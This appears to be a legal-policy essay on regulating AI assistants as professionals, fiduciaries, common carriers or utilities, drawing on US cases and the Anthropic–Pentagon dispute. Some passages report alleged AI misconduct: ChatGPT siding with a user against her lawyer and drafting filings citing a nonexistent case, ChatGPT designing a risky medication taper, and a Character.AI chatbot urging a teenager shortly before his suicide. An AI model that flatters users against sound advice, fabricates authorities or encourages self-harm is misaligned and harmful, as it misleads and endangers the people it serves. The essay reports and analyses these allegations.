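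Legal self-help software is an even closer comparison. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that the company selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal forms, was practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature quickly exempted such products if they stated clearly that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. Accepting a disclaimer in place of a licence was easier for a program that picked from prewritten documents than it would be for an assistant, which writes a new letter for each user.

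### How far the state may regulate what professionals say

In the United States, calling an assistant a professional would not subject all its answers to regulation, because professionals have strong speech rights.

California required crisis pregnancy clinics to give their clients certain statements, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it defended the law as a regulation of "professional speech". The Supreme Court refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. But it accepted that a state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial dealings, and may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. For example, a state can require surgeons to explain the risks of an operation, because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault.

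The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but expressly allowed them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the law as applied to her talk therapy regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it much more strictly. Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment.

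The ruling is narrower than some accounts of it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the stricter standard, but did not strike the law down, and Chiles did not object to the ban on physical techniques. Inserra, who uses the case against Colorado's AI law, writes that the Court held the therapy ban unconstitutional as applied to Chiles, which slightly overstates the formal result. However, SCOTUSblog reads the opinion as a strong hint that the ban will fail.

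Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's law from licensing laws and malpractice suits, which leaves states with both tools. Licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession and don't dictate a professional's point of view. Malpractice suits require a patient to prove an injury caused by a breach of the duty of care, which leaves room for unorthodox opinions. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law restricting what counsellors or doctors say without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". A ban on recommending doses of prescription drugs without a medical history might be such a law, since it takes no side in any debate.

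Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, objected that Chiles was treating minors under a state licence, not "speaking in the ether", and that states have regulated medical treatment for generations. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* likewise warns that the decision sharply reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say.

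*Chiles* is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to keep a developer's politics out of an assistant. If a state can't make a licensed counsellor take its side on gender identity, it will struggle to make an assistant do so, assuming courts give the assistant's output comparable protection. The comparison is also odd because Colorado was regulating licence holders, and an assistant doesn't hold a licence. The state conceded at oral argument that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give. A developer may still be right to adopt the professional norm of serving the client's aims, but an American state has limited power to enforce it.

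### Laws aimed at AI advice

States have tried several ways of applying professional rules to assistants anyway. New York's Senate Bill S7263 was the most ambitious. The original version would have barred a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered medicine, law, psychology, dentistry, nursing and other professions, and would have let injured users sue. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the sponsors' reason was that professional advice should come only from licensed humans.

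The AI committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) filed a memo supporting the bill. Barthold calls the bill protectionism and argues that it would hurt the people least able to pay a lawyer or doctor, and that it would discourage answers that merely explain a statute or survey treatment options. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot with a made-up bar number is a real danger, but objects that the bill was vague and reached far beyond impersonation.

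The Senate rewrote the bill on May 26, 2026. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would forbid a company to knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner, real or fictitious. The company would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but this notice would be no defence if the chatbot then posed as a doctor. The company would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The bill no longer allows private suits, but the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, and it was still there in September.

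This version would probably allow the letter to the Chicago landlord, as long as the assistant didn't claim to be a lawyer. It is also close to Barthold's recommended ban on false claims of licensure and on deception that leads people to rely on a chatbot when they need a professional.

Utah and Illinois have taken different approaches in their laws on mental health. Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist. Barthold says the chatbot must disclose that it isn't human, its supplier must protect users' data more strictly, and it may not slip in advertisements. A supplier without a detailed safety policy and extensive information about how it trained the model may be liable for unlicensed practice. Most of these are duties a therapist would have, imposed here without a therapist's licence. Barthold worries that developers may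 train their models to avoid personal subjects because nobody can say where therapy ends and life advice begins.

Illinois's HB 1806, signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. It bars companies from offering therapy by AI but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative help. The law firm Dechert lists comparable laws in Nevada and Tennessee, all narrower than New York's bill. A developer challenging the Illinois law would surely cite *Chiles*, because therapy by chatbot consists entirely of words. Illinois could answer that its law, like traditional licensing laws, decides who may practise and favours no viewpoint. The state has the stronger argument when a product is sold as therapy, but its case would be harder to make against a general-purpose assistant whose user happens to mention that she is grieving.

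### The suits alleging unlicensed practice

Existing licensing laws may apply to assistants. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over the conduct of a ChatGPT user, Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives Nippon Life's account of what happened next. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce dozens of court filings, one of which cited a case that doesn't exist. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence.

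*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) points out that a friend who had done what ChatGPT did for Dela Torre would plainly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't cover their helpers. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that widens access to justice, and says that a system which predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life alleges. Kalish thinks these positions are inconsistent. They are more compatible than Kalish suggests, since a book of legal forms is also useful and has no intentions. But the point about intent is a better answer to the claim of interference than to the claim of unlicensed practice, because a business that prepares legal documents for the public can't escape licensing rules merely because its machines have no intentions.

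The court may never address that issue. Kalish notes that Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which seems the more obvious law to use, but Nippon Life sued under a nineteenth-century act written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026.

It is also odd that the party seeking the law's protection is Dela Torre's opponent. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the older act protected a litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", and here that litigant was Dela Torre. A suit in California is closer to the original purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive.

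### Making developers fiduciaries

Some scholars would impose a professional's duties without requiring a licence. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally for another person, as a lawyer must for a client. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed a version of this for online companies. Clients have to tell a professional things that could hurt them, and they can't easily check the professional's work, so the law imposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that people who hand their data to an online service are in a similar position. He proposed narrower duties than a doctor's, chiefly a duty not to invite people's trust and then use their information against them. Such duties are also easier to defend under the First Amendment, because the law already stops doctors from revealing patients' secrets and few people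 regard this as censorship.

In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied a related idea to AI, arguing that designers should make loyalty to the user an explicit goal and be open about conflicts of interest. This could mean, for example, that a developer may not train an assistant to recommend the developer's own products while it appears to give disinterested advice.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a business that relies on targeted advertising profits from the data the new duty would protect. They also feared that the proposal would distract from the largest companies' market power. The advertising objection is weaker for an assistant that people pay for by subscription, but it applies again when the assistant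 carries advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence answers. Newspapers make the same promise about their advertisers, but a patient would be right to worry about a doctor who took money from drug companies and promised that it would not influence their advice.

A fiduciary label alone wouldn't remove the First Amendment problem, either. In *Lowe*, White imagined Congress declaring editorial writers fiduciaries for their readers and then licensing them, and was sure the courts would strike this down. A legislature would have to show that users depend on assistants as clients depend on advisers. That is easier to show for the tenant with her lease than for someone asking about the French Revolution.

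Clients can also mistake agreement for loyalty. If Nippon Life's account is accurate, ChatGPT took Dela Torre's side against her lawyer, and she may well have felt it was her only loyal adviser. Her lawyer was more loyal in the professional sense, because he told her she had no case.

### How well the role fits

An assistant can fairly claim some of a professional's knowledge. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench (2025), a test that scores a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria the physicians wrote. When doctors judge answers by a medical standard, they are doing something more like examining a trainee than choosing a newspaper's opinion pieces. However, a developer sets its own examination and decides what counts as a pass, while a medical school answers to outside bodies that decide what a doctor must know.

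A licence also gives a professional board one person to question, discipline and, if necessary, bar from practice. Removing an assistant would take an adviser away from millions of people, most of whom had no complaint. The threat of removal, which keeps an individual doctor careful, is therefore hard to use against a developer, and fines or lawsuits have to provide more of the deterrence.

The comparison is also weak because an assistant usually knows less about its client than a professional does. A doctor can examine a patient, order a test or telephone the previous doctor, while an assistant usually has only what the user tells it or uploads. Bertina and Shakeri note that the underlying model doesn't retain earlier conversations, although products add stored notes that make it seem to. These notes help, but the assistant is still in the position of a doctor who has only ever corresponded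 with a patient, and such a doctor would be cautious about changing a prescription.

In early rulings on confidentiality, American courts have so far not treated an assistant as a lawyer. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could see documents that a fraud defendant had prepared using Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The separate protection for material prepared for litigation didn't help him either, because he had acted without his lawyers' direction. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over records of her ChatGPT use. But the judge was protecting her own preparation for her case and regarded ChatGPT as a tool, which makes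 an assistant more like a notebook than an adviser.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that conversations with an assistant should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. There's a good argument for this, since people already confide in assistants as if they had that protection. But the law protects a client's secrets as part of an arrangement in which the adviser also owes the client care and loyalty and can lose the right to practise. A developer that asks for the same confidentiality should expect questions about whether it would accept similar duties and penalties.

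Finally, a professional can turn a client away, and a lawyer has reason to, since filing a baseless motion in an American federal court risks a penalty. Dela Torre's lawyer declined to reopen her settled case, which gave her useful information. Developers also train their assistants to refuse, but mainly when a request is dangerous or illegal, and a user can rephrase the question or try another assistant. Nippon Life contends that ChatGPT had the information about the settlement and drafted the motion anyway. A developer that took the adviser comparison seriously would train its model to tell a user in her position, before drafting anything, that the release she signed probably ended the matter.

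## The case that an assistant is a common carrier or a public utility

Unlike a lawyer, who can turn clients away, a telephone company generally has to serve anyone who pays, whatever they intend to say. Some critics want a similar rule for AI developers, whom they call common carriers or public utilities, often without distinguishing the two. A common carrier must take all customers and their messages on equal terms, while a public utility supplies something people depend on, such as water, on terms that a regulator controls. Telephone companies were traditionally both, but a business can be one without being the other. A water company is a utility that carries no messages, and a taxi firm may have to take all customers without being considered a utility.

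The difference matters because a publisher treated as a carrier would have little say over content, while one treated as a utility would mainly lose control over its business terms and may still express its opinions.

Both labels also have tactical appeal. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, thinks the First Amendment will probably favour companies when their speech rights conflict with those of users. He therefore predicts that American reformers on the left and the right will try to turn disputes about online speech into statutory and technical ones. Calling a company a carrier is one way to try this.

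### What makes a business a common carrier

American courts have used several tests for common carriage, and a business can pass one and fail another.

The most widely used test is whether the business holds itself out as serving everybody. In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a radio operator is a carrier if it offers to serve any potential user, but not if it decides case by case whom to deal with. Other cases rely on market power. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the charges of Chicago's grain warehouses, which nine firms controlled and which Midwestern farmers could hardly avoid. Courts have also pointed to public importance, as the Supreme Court did in 1914 when it allowed Kansas to regulate fire insurance rates. Importance is a poor test by itself, because newspapers are important too and people usually give that as a reason not to regulate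 them.

Assistants seem to meet the holding-out test reasonably well, since almost any adult can open an account. But users must accept a usage policy, and the assistant openly refuses some requests. In 2017 two federal judges defended the "net neutrality" rules then in force, which made internet providers carry all lawful traffic equally. They added that the rules would not cover a provider that clearly told its customers it was selling an edited version of the internet. A published model specification closely resembles such a notice. A developer could therefore escape the holding-out test by being open about its rules. This gives developers a good reason to be open, but it makes the test a weak basis for imposing a duty on them.

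Justice Clarence Thomas gave the carrier argument its best-known modern statement in April 2021, in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. The case concerned President Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter and became moot when he left office. Thomas agreed that it was moot but wrote a solo concurrence about Twitter's own power, since the company had removed Trump's account. He thought digital platforms resemble telephone companies because they are networks that carry information from one user to another. He did not think the existence of alternatives defeated the comparison, because a traveller could always avoid a toll bridge by swimming the Charles River. He concluded only that there was a fair argument that legislatures could treat some platforms as carriers.

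In *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021), Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, argued that a law could probably require a platform to host a user's page, because people who look for the page don't take it for the platform's opinion. But he argued that the platform must remain free to choose which posts it recommends, because recommendations are the platform's own speech. He was unsure whether even the hosting rule would be wise.

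If Volokh is right, an assistant's answers are harder to regulate than a platform's recommendations, because the assistant's software also writes the words. The parts of the service that resemble hosting are less visible, including a user's account and saved conversations, and the applications that other businesses build on the model.

### How courts treated search engines and social media

A search engine is the closest earlier comparison, because it answers a question and has to choose which result to put first. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy writers who said the Chinese search engine Baidu had hidden their work. The judge compared Baidu's choices to a newspaper editor's.

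In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare that Google Search was a common carrier or a public utility under Ohio law. Ohio mainly objected that Google placed its own services, such as its flight search, above its competitors'. In May 2022 the judge in *Ohio v. Google* refused to dismiss the common-carrier claim. The ruling allowed Ohio to try to prove that claim but did not establish that Google Search was a common carrier.

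Ohio's complaint was about a company favouring its own products, so the state could have won without anyone deciding what counts as a fair answer to a political question. The European Union's Digital Markets Act addresses the same problem without using the word "carrier". It bars large companies designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own services above rivals'. A similar rule could stop an assistant from steering travellers to its developer's booking service.

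Texas's 2021 social media law declared the largest platforms to be common carriers, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether platforms could be treated that way. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit accepted the idea, partly because the platforms had invited everyone to join. In the parallel Florida case, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit wrote that the platforms had never offered to carry everything, since users agree to community standards when they sign up. He added that a legislature can't take away a company's First Amendment rights by relabelling it. The Supreme Court's majority in *Moody* then sided with the platforms on curated feeds without addressing the carrier argument, an omission Justice Alito criticized.

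Newsom's last point seems right. If a state could make an editor a common carrier by statute, Florida could have saved its right-of-reply law by calling *The Miami Herald* a common carrier.

### A telephone company doesn't write the reply

The main difficulty is that a carrier transports something that already exists, while an assistant mostly produces something new. Congress defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A user might send an assistant a 12-word question and get back 400 words that nobody had written. The same statute classifies services that generate or transform information as "information services", which don't have a carrier's duties. In January 2025 a federal appeals court put even home broadband in that category. Congress could rewrite the definitions, but assistants would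 still be generating text rather than transporting it.

A recent copyright decision supports the distinction between composing and carrying. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Finds LLM Coding Agent Outputs Did Not Violate Digital Millenium* (2026) describes a suit by programmers whose code had helped train GitHub's coding tools. The appeals court contrasted these tools with search engines, which retrieve existing material, and treated the tools as learning from existing works to create new ones. The court did not rule on carriage, and calling the output new doesn't make the developer its author. But it is hard to say that a tool carries other people's messages if its output is a new work.

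Even if a developer doesn't carry particular messages, a duty to carry all *views* equally would require it to decide which views count. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Besides "yes" and "no", people argue for a different figure, for one that varies by region, for leaving the matter to the states, and for having no minimum wage at all. Giving each view equal space would give abolition as much room as a modest increase, although far fewer people support abolition. If the developer allocated space by popularity instead, it would have to choose between the opinions of voters and those of economists, and an unpopular view might get half a sentence.

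Presenting the evidence raises the same problem. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that gradually raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would eliminate about 1.4 million jobs and lift about 900,000 people out of poverty. An answer can include both numbers, but one has to come first, and many readers will take it as the main point. Some economists also thought the job estimate was too high, and either including or omitting their criticism helps one side. If the user asked for the best case for $15 to prepare for a debate, an answer that gave every view equal space would be useless to her.

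A telephone company does not face these choices, because its callers supply the messages and it can treat them equally by connecting every call. The American rule on equal broadcasting opportunities for political candidates is workable for a similar reason, since the law identifies the candidates and airtime can be measured. No one can draw up a comparable list of positions on the minimum wage. If a state ordered "equal carriage" of views, either the developer would decide what counts as equal and keep its editorial role, or the state would decide and take over that role.

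The carrier comparison works better when the user has written the message. If someone asks an assistant to correct the spelling in her letter to a senator about abortion, or to translate it into Spanish, the opinions are hers and the assistant should leave them unchanged. Equal treatment is also easier to test here, because an auditor could submit pairs of letters that differ only in which side they take and compare how often the assistant refuses, softens the argument or adds an unrequested caveat.

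A developer that wants users to trust its assistant should hold it to this standard. It is less clear whether an American state could require this, because an assistant does more than a telephone line and the developer could cite the website designer's victory over Colorado in *303 Creative*. The developer's case would be weaker than hers, though, because nobody assumes that the maker of a spell-checker agrees with the letters it corrects.

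### The argument from dependence

The argument for treating AI as a utility starts from the worry that people and businesses may come to depend on a few suppliers who can raise prices, favour their own products or cut customers off. It doesn't require an assistant to carry anything the way a common carrier does.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman developed the fullest version of this case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. They find the most serious concentration in the lower layers, where few companies can make advanced chips or afford huge data centres. Their remedies come from the law of railways, banks and power companies. One is a duty to serve similar customers on similar terms. Another is structural separation, which would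 stop a company that controls an essential layer from competing with its own customers in the layer above. They also propose a "public option", in which government would offer computing or models itself.

These remedies address economic power, and most would apply without anyone reading a model's outputs. If a cloud company had to offer rival developers the same price as its own AI division, each developer could still train its models to have whatever political outlook it liked. The rule would also help a small developer with unusual views survive.

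Developers have encouraged the comparison. Sam Altman told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that he expected intelligence to become a utility, like electricity or water, that people would buy on a meter. In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, he suggested that people might eventually regard access to AI as a fundamental human right. These remarks are partly salesmanship, since a company raising money for data centres wants investors to compare them to power stations. The remarks don't create a legal duty, but it would be awkward for a company to describe its product as a human right and then insist that it may cut off anyone for any reason.

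Assistants are probably not utilities today. Water companies are usually monopolies because a second set of pipes would be wasteful, whereas several developers have trained competing models at great expense. A person who dislikes one assistant can paste the same question into another. Switching is harder for a hospital or software company that has built its systems around one model, so the dependence argument is currently stronger for business customers than for individual users.

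Classifying assistants as utilities would not settle what they may output. In *Consolidated Edison* (1980), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop an electricity company from putting leaflets in favour of nuclear power in its customers' bills. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986), it held that California could not make a utility include a critical group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Both companies were regulated monopolies but kept a publisher's freedom over what they said. An American developer could likewise have its prices and service standards regulated and still choose its model's values.

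A regulator might argue that it could control the quality of answers as it does the quality of water. Perhaps it could for some answers, since a dose of paracetamol is right or wrong much as a lead level is, but there is no equivalent laboratory test for an answer about the minimum wage.

### Accounts, access, cut-offs and prices

A duty to serve makes most sense for decisions about who can be a customer. A developer can make those decisions separately from decisions about what the model outputs, so a rule against closing accounts because of the holder's religion or political party would not change the model's answers.

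Access to the programming interface, which other companies use to build products on a model, raises harder questions because the developer may compete with those companies. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. That is a normal business reason, and newspapers don't generally have to supply their rivals. But the cut also left Windsurf's customers, who had done nothing wrong, with a worse product.

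Even publishers aren't completely free to choose whom they supply. The Associated Press, a news agency that newspapers own jointly, once let its members block local competitors from joining. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law and that the First Amendment was no defence. The agency had to change its membership rules but could go on writing the news as it liked. A rule on access to a model could work the same way, with exceptions for security and for customers trying to copy the model.

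Utility law also offers useful ideas about cutting off service. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to give customers notice and a chance to dispute a bill before disconnecting them. That constitutional rule does not bind private companies, as the Court had established in a 1974 case about a private electricity supplier, so American legislators would have to write an equivalent rule for AI developers. The rule could cover withdrawn models as well as closed accounts. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, many users complained, and it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Requiring a few months' notice would be milder than the traditional rule for telephone companies, which needed federal approval to discontinue a service.

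One California case weighs against a duty to serve, however, because some customers are dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes the complaint of a woman whose former boyfriend had stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that an employee restored it the next day, treating the deactivation as a mistake. In November she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report extremely serious but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he was about to be released when she sued. In April 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to suspend his account, and OpenAI objected.

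One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the legal theory used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. It depends on OpenAI having been free to refuse him, and carriers often can't refuse customers. In 1974 New York's highest court held that a telephone company was not responsible for a subscriber's defamatory recorded messages, partly because the company had to supply its equipment for any legal use. A strict duty to serve could therefore give OpenAI a defence and leave the woman worse off. A sensible rule would let a developer suspend someone quickly when there is evidence of a threat, and then give that person the reasons and a way to appeal.

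Price regulation looks premature. A utility commission typically sets prices that cover a company's costs and allow a reasonable profit, which suits a monopoly with pipes that last for decades. An AI developer's costs and products change every few months, and competitors can undercut it. A rule against charging similar customers different prices would be easier to administer, and it would address the most worrying case, a developer overcharging a business that competes with it.

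### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make the AI developer Anthropic serve it on something close to a carrier's terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed account.

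The Department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

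This dispute was about how the Department could use the model. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see what the Department did with the model. The newspaper comparison is little help because newspapers aren't used to control drones. The carrier comparison fits somewhat better, since a telephone company doesn't judge whether a general's lawful call is wise. But a telephone line works equally well whatever the general says, whereas Anthropic objected partly on the grounds that its product would work badly for the restricted uses.

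At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and using it this way would have been a clear case of compulsory service. Hegseth also said that the Department had many other suppliers to choose from, which weakened the case for compelling Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that by June the Department had completed about two-thirds of its move to competitors, including OpenAI and Google.

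Thayer (2026) makes the best argument for the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*: a supplier that military operations depend on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to insist on broad terms before signing a contract, or to buy elsewhere, and Anthropic never disputed the Department's right to do either.

The government went much further. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

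Lin blocked these measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She did not believe the government's claim that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. The Department had accepted the restrictions for two years and praised Claude, and the punishment came the day after Amodei published a statement about the dispute. Officials also kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic that a deal was very close.

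This victory gives the publisher argument only limited support. FIRE (2026) and its allies had urged Lin to hold that Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, are protected speech. She ruled for Anthropic without doing so, and she expressly left undecided its claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. The protected speech in her ruling was Amodei's essays, interviews and statements, and Anthropic's explanations of its position to the Department. A drill maker could have won on the same ground if officials had punished it for a newspaper article. Lin also didn't decide who should set the limits on military AI. In her March order, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called that a question of public policy outside the case and accepted that the Department could look for a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

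Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington on September 25 under a different statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that two of the three judges thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks. They also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy, had caused the exclusion. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought they were irrelevant under the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

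In Colorado, xAI described training a model to decline or prefer certain answers as expression. The majority in Washington treated similar work as a supplier interfering with its own product, which is uncomfortable for developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a buyer may reject a product for features that a state may not forbid. The ruling could also reach ordinary commercial terms. National Law Review points out that the government might now treat a software company as a risk simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

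The exclusion from defence work therefore remained in force in late November, while Anthropic's October 13 request for a rehearing by the full appeals court was pending. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there after Lin's August judgment.

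Congress might settle part of the dispute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in Lin's court, mentions a defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect a developer's freedom to refuse a lawful customer's terms, a freedom that common carriers largely lack.

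## Whether text that no editor read is anyone's editorial choice

The carrier comparison fails mainly because an assistant produces new text instead of transporting someone else's. This also weakens the publisher comparison, because nobody at the developer writes the text or reads it before the user does. A newspaper editor can cut a worrying sentence before the paper goes to press, but a developer can only make choices in advance, about data, rubrics and rules, and then see what text the model produces.

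Under the European Union's AI Act, a business that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The American argument is about whether a choice made in training extends to each output. If a developer trains a model never to explain how to make nerve gas, the model's refusal to give instructions plainly carries out the developer's decision, even though no employee saw the request. But if the same model gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant, it plainly isn't carrying out a decision by anyone at the developer. Most outputs fall somewhere between these cases.

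### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the problem in her separate opinion in *Moody*, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. In her first example, people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects this even if the algorithm does most of the deleting alone, because it carries out a choice that people have already made.

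She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked about a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to determine what is hateful. She suggested that the technology may, in that case, weaken the link between the removal and any human decision.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, explicitly contrasted platforms with newspapers. In 1974, he wrote, human editors assigned the articles and copy editors went over the typescript with a blue pencil, while a platform's algorithms may rank posts by factors the platform doesn't know. Neither opinion answered the question it raised.

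Barrett's distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because newspaper owners often give instructions as vague as "remove hateful content." An owner who tells an editor to keep the paper tasteful leaves the editor to decide what is tasteful. But the editor is a person with First Amendment rights, so the editor's choice is protected even if the owner hasn't made one. When a model fills in the details, perhaps nobody makes a protected choice. That depends largely on how much detail the developer supplies, since a developer who writes a 50-page definition of hatred with worked examples decides far more than one who writes only "hateful."

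### What the court decided in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, gave up basketball, and saw a therapist who didn't know about the app. In February 2024 he asked one of the characters what it would say if he could come home right now. It urged him to, and he took his own life moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

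In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the companies being sued argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of that defence in her order of May 21, 2025. She held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive information, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of her young male customers. But the companies still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. They had mostly listed things it resembled, such as characters in video games, and Conway wanted to know how it resembled them. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief arguing that the outputs lacked any human intent.

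Conway thought the app's output looked more like Barrett's doubtful examples than her easy one. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She let the main claims go forward, and for some of them she treated the app as a product.

Conway did not rule that outputs are *not* speech. She was deciding a request to dismiss the case, before either side had presented evidence about how the model was trained. Barrett had also been discussing software that removes other people's posts, which is different from composing replies. Barthold complains that judges keep treating Barrett's questions as answers, and names Conway, a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court, although the last two cases concerned social media.

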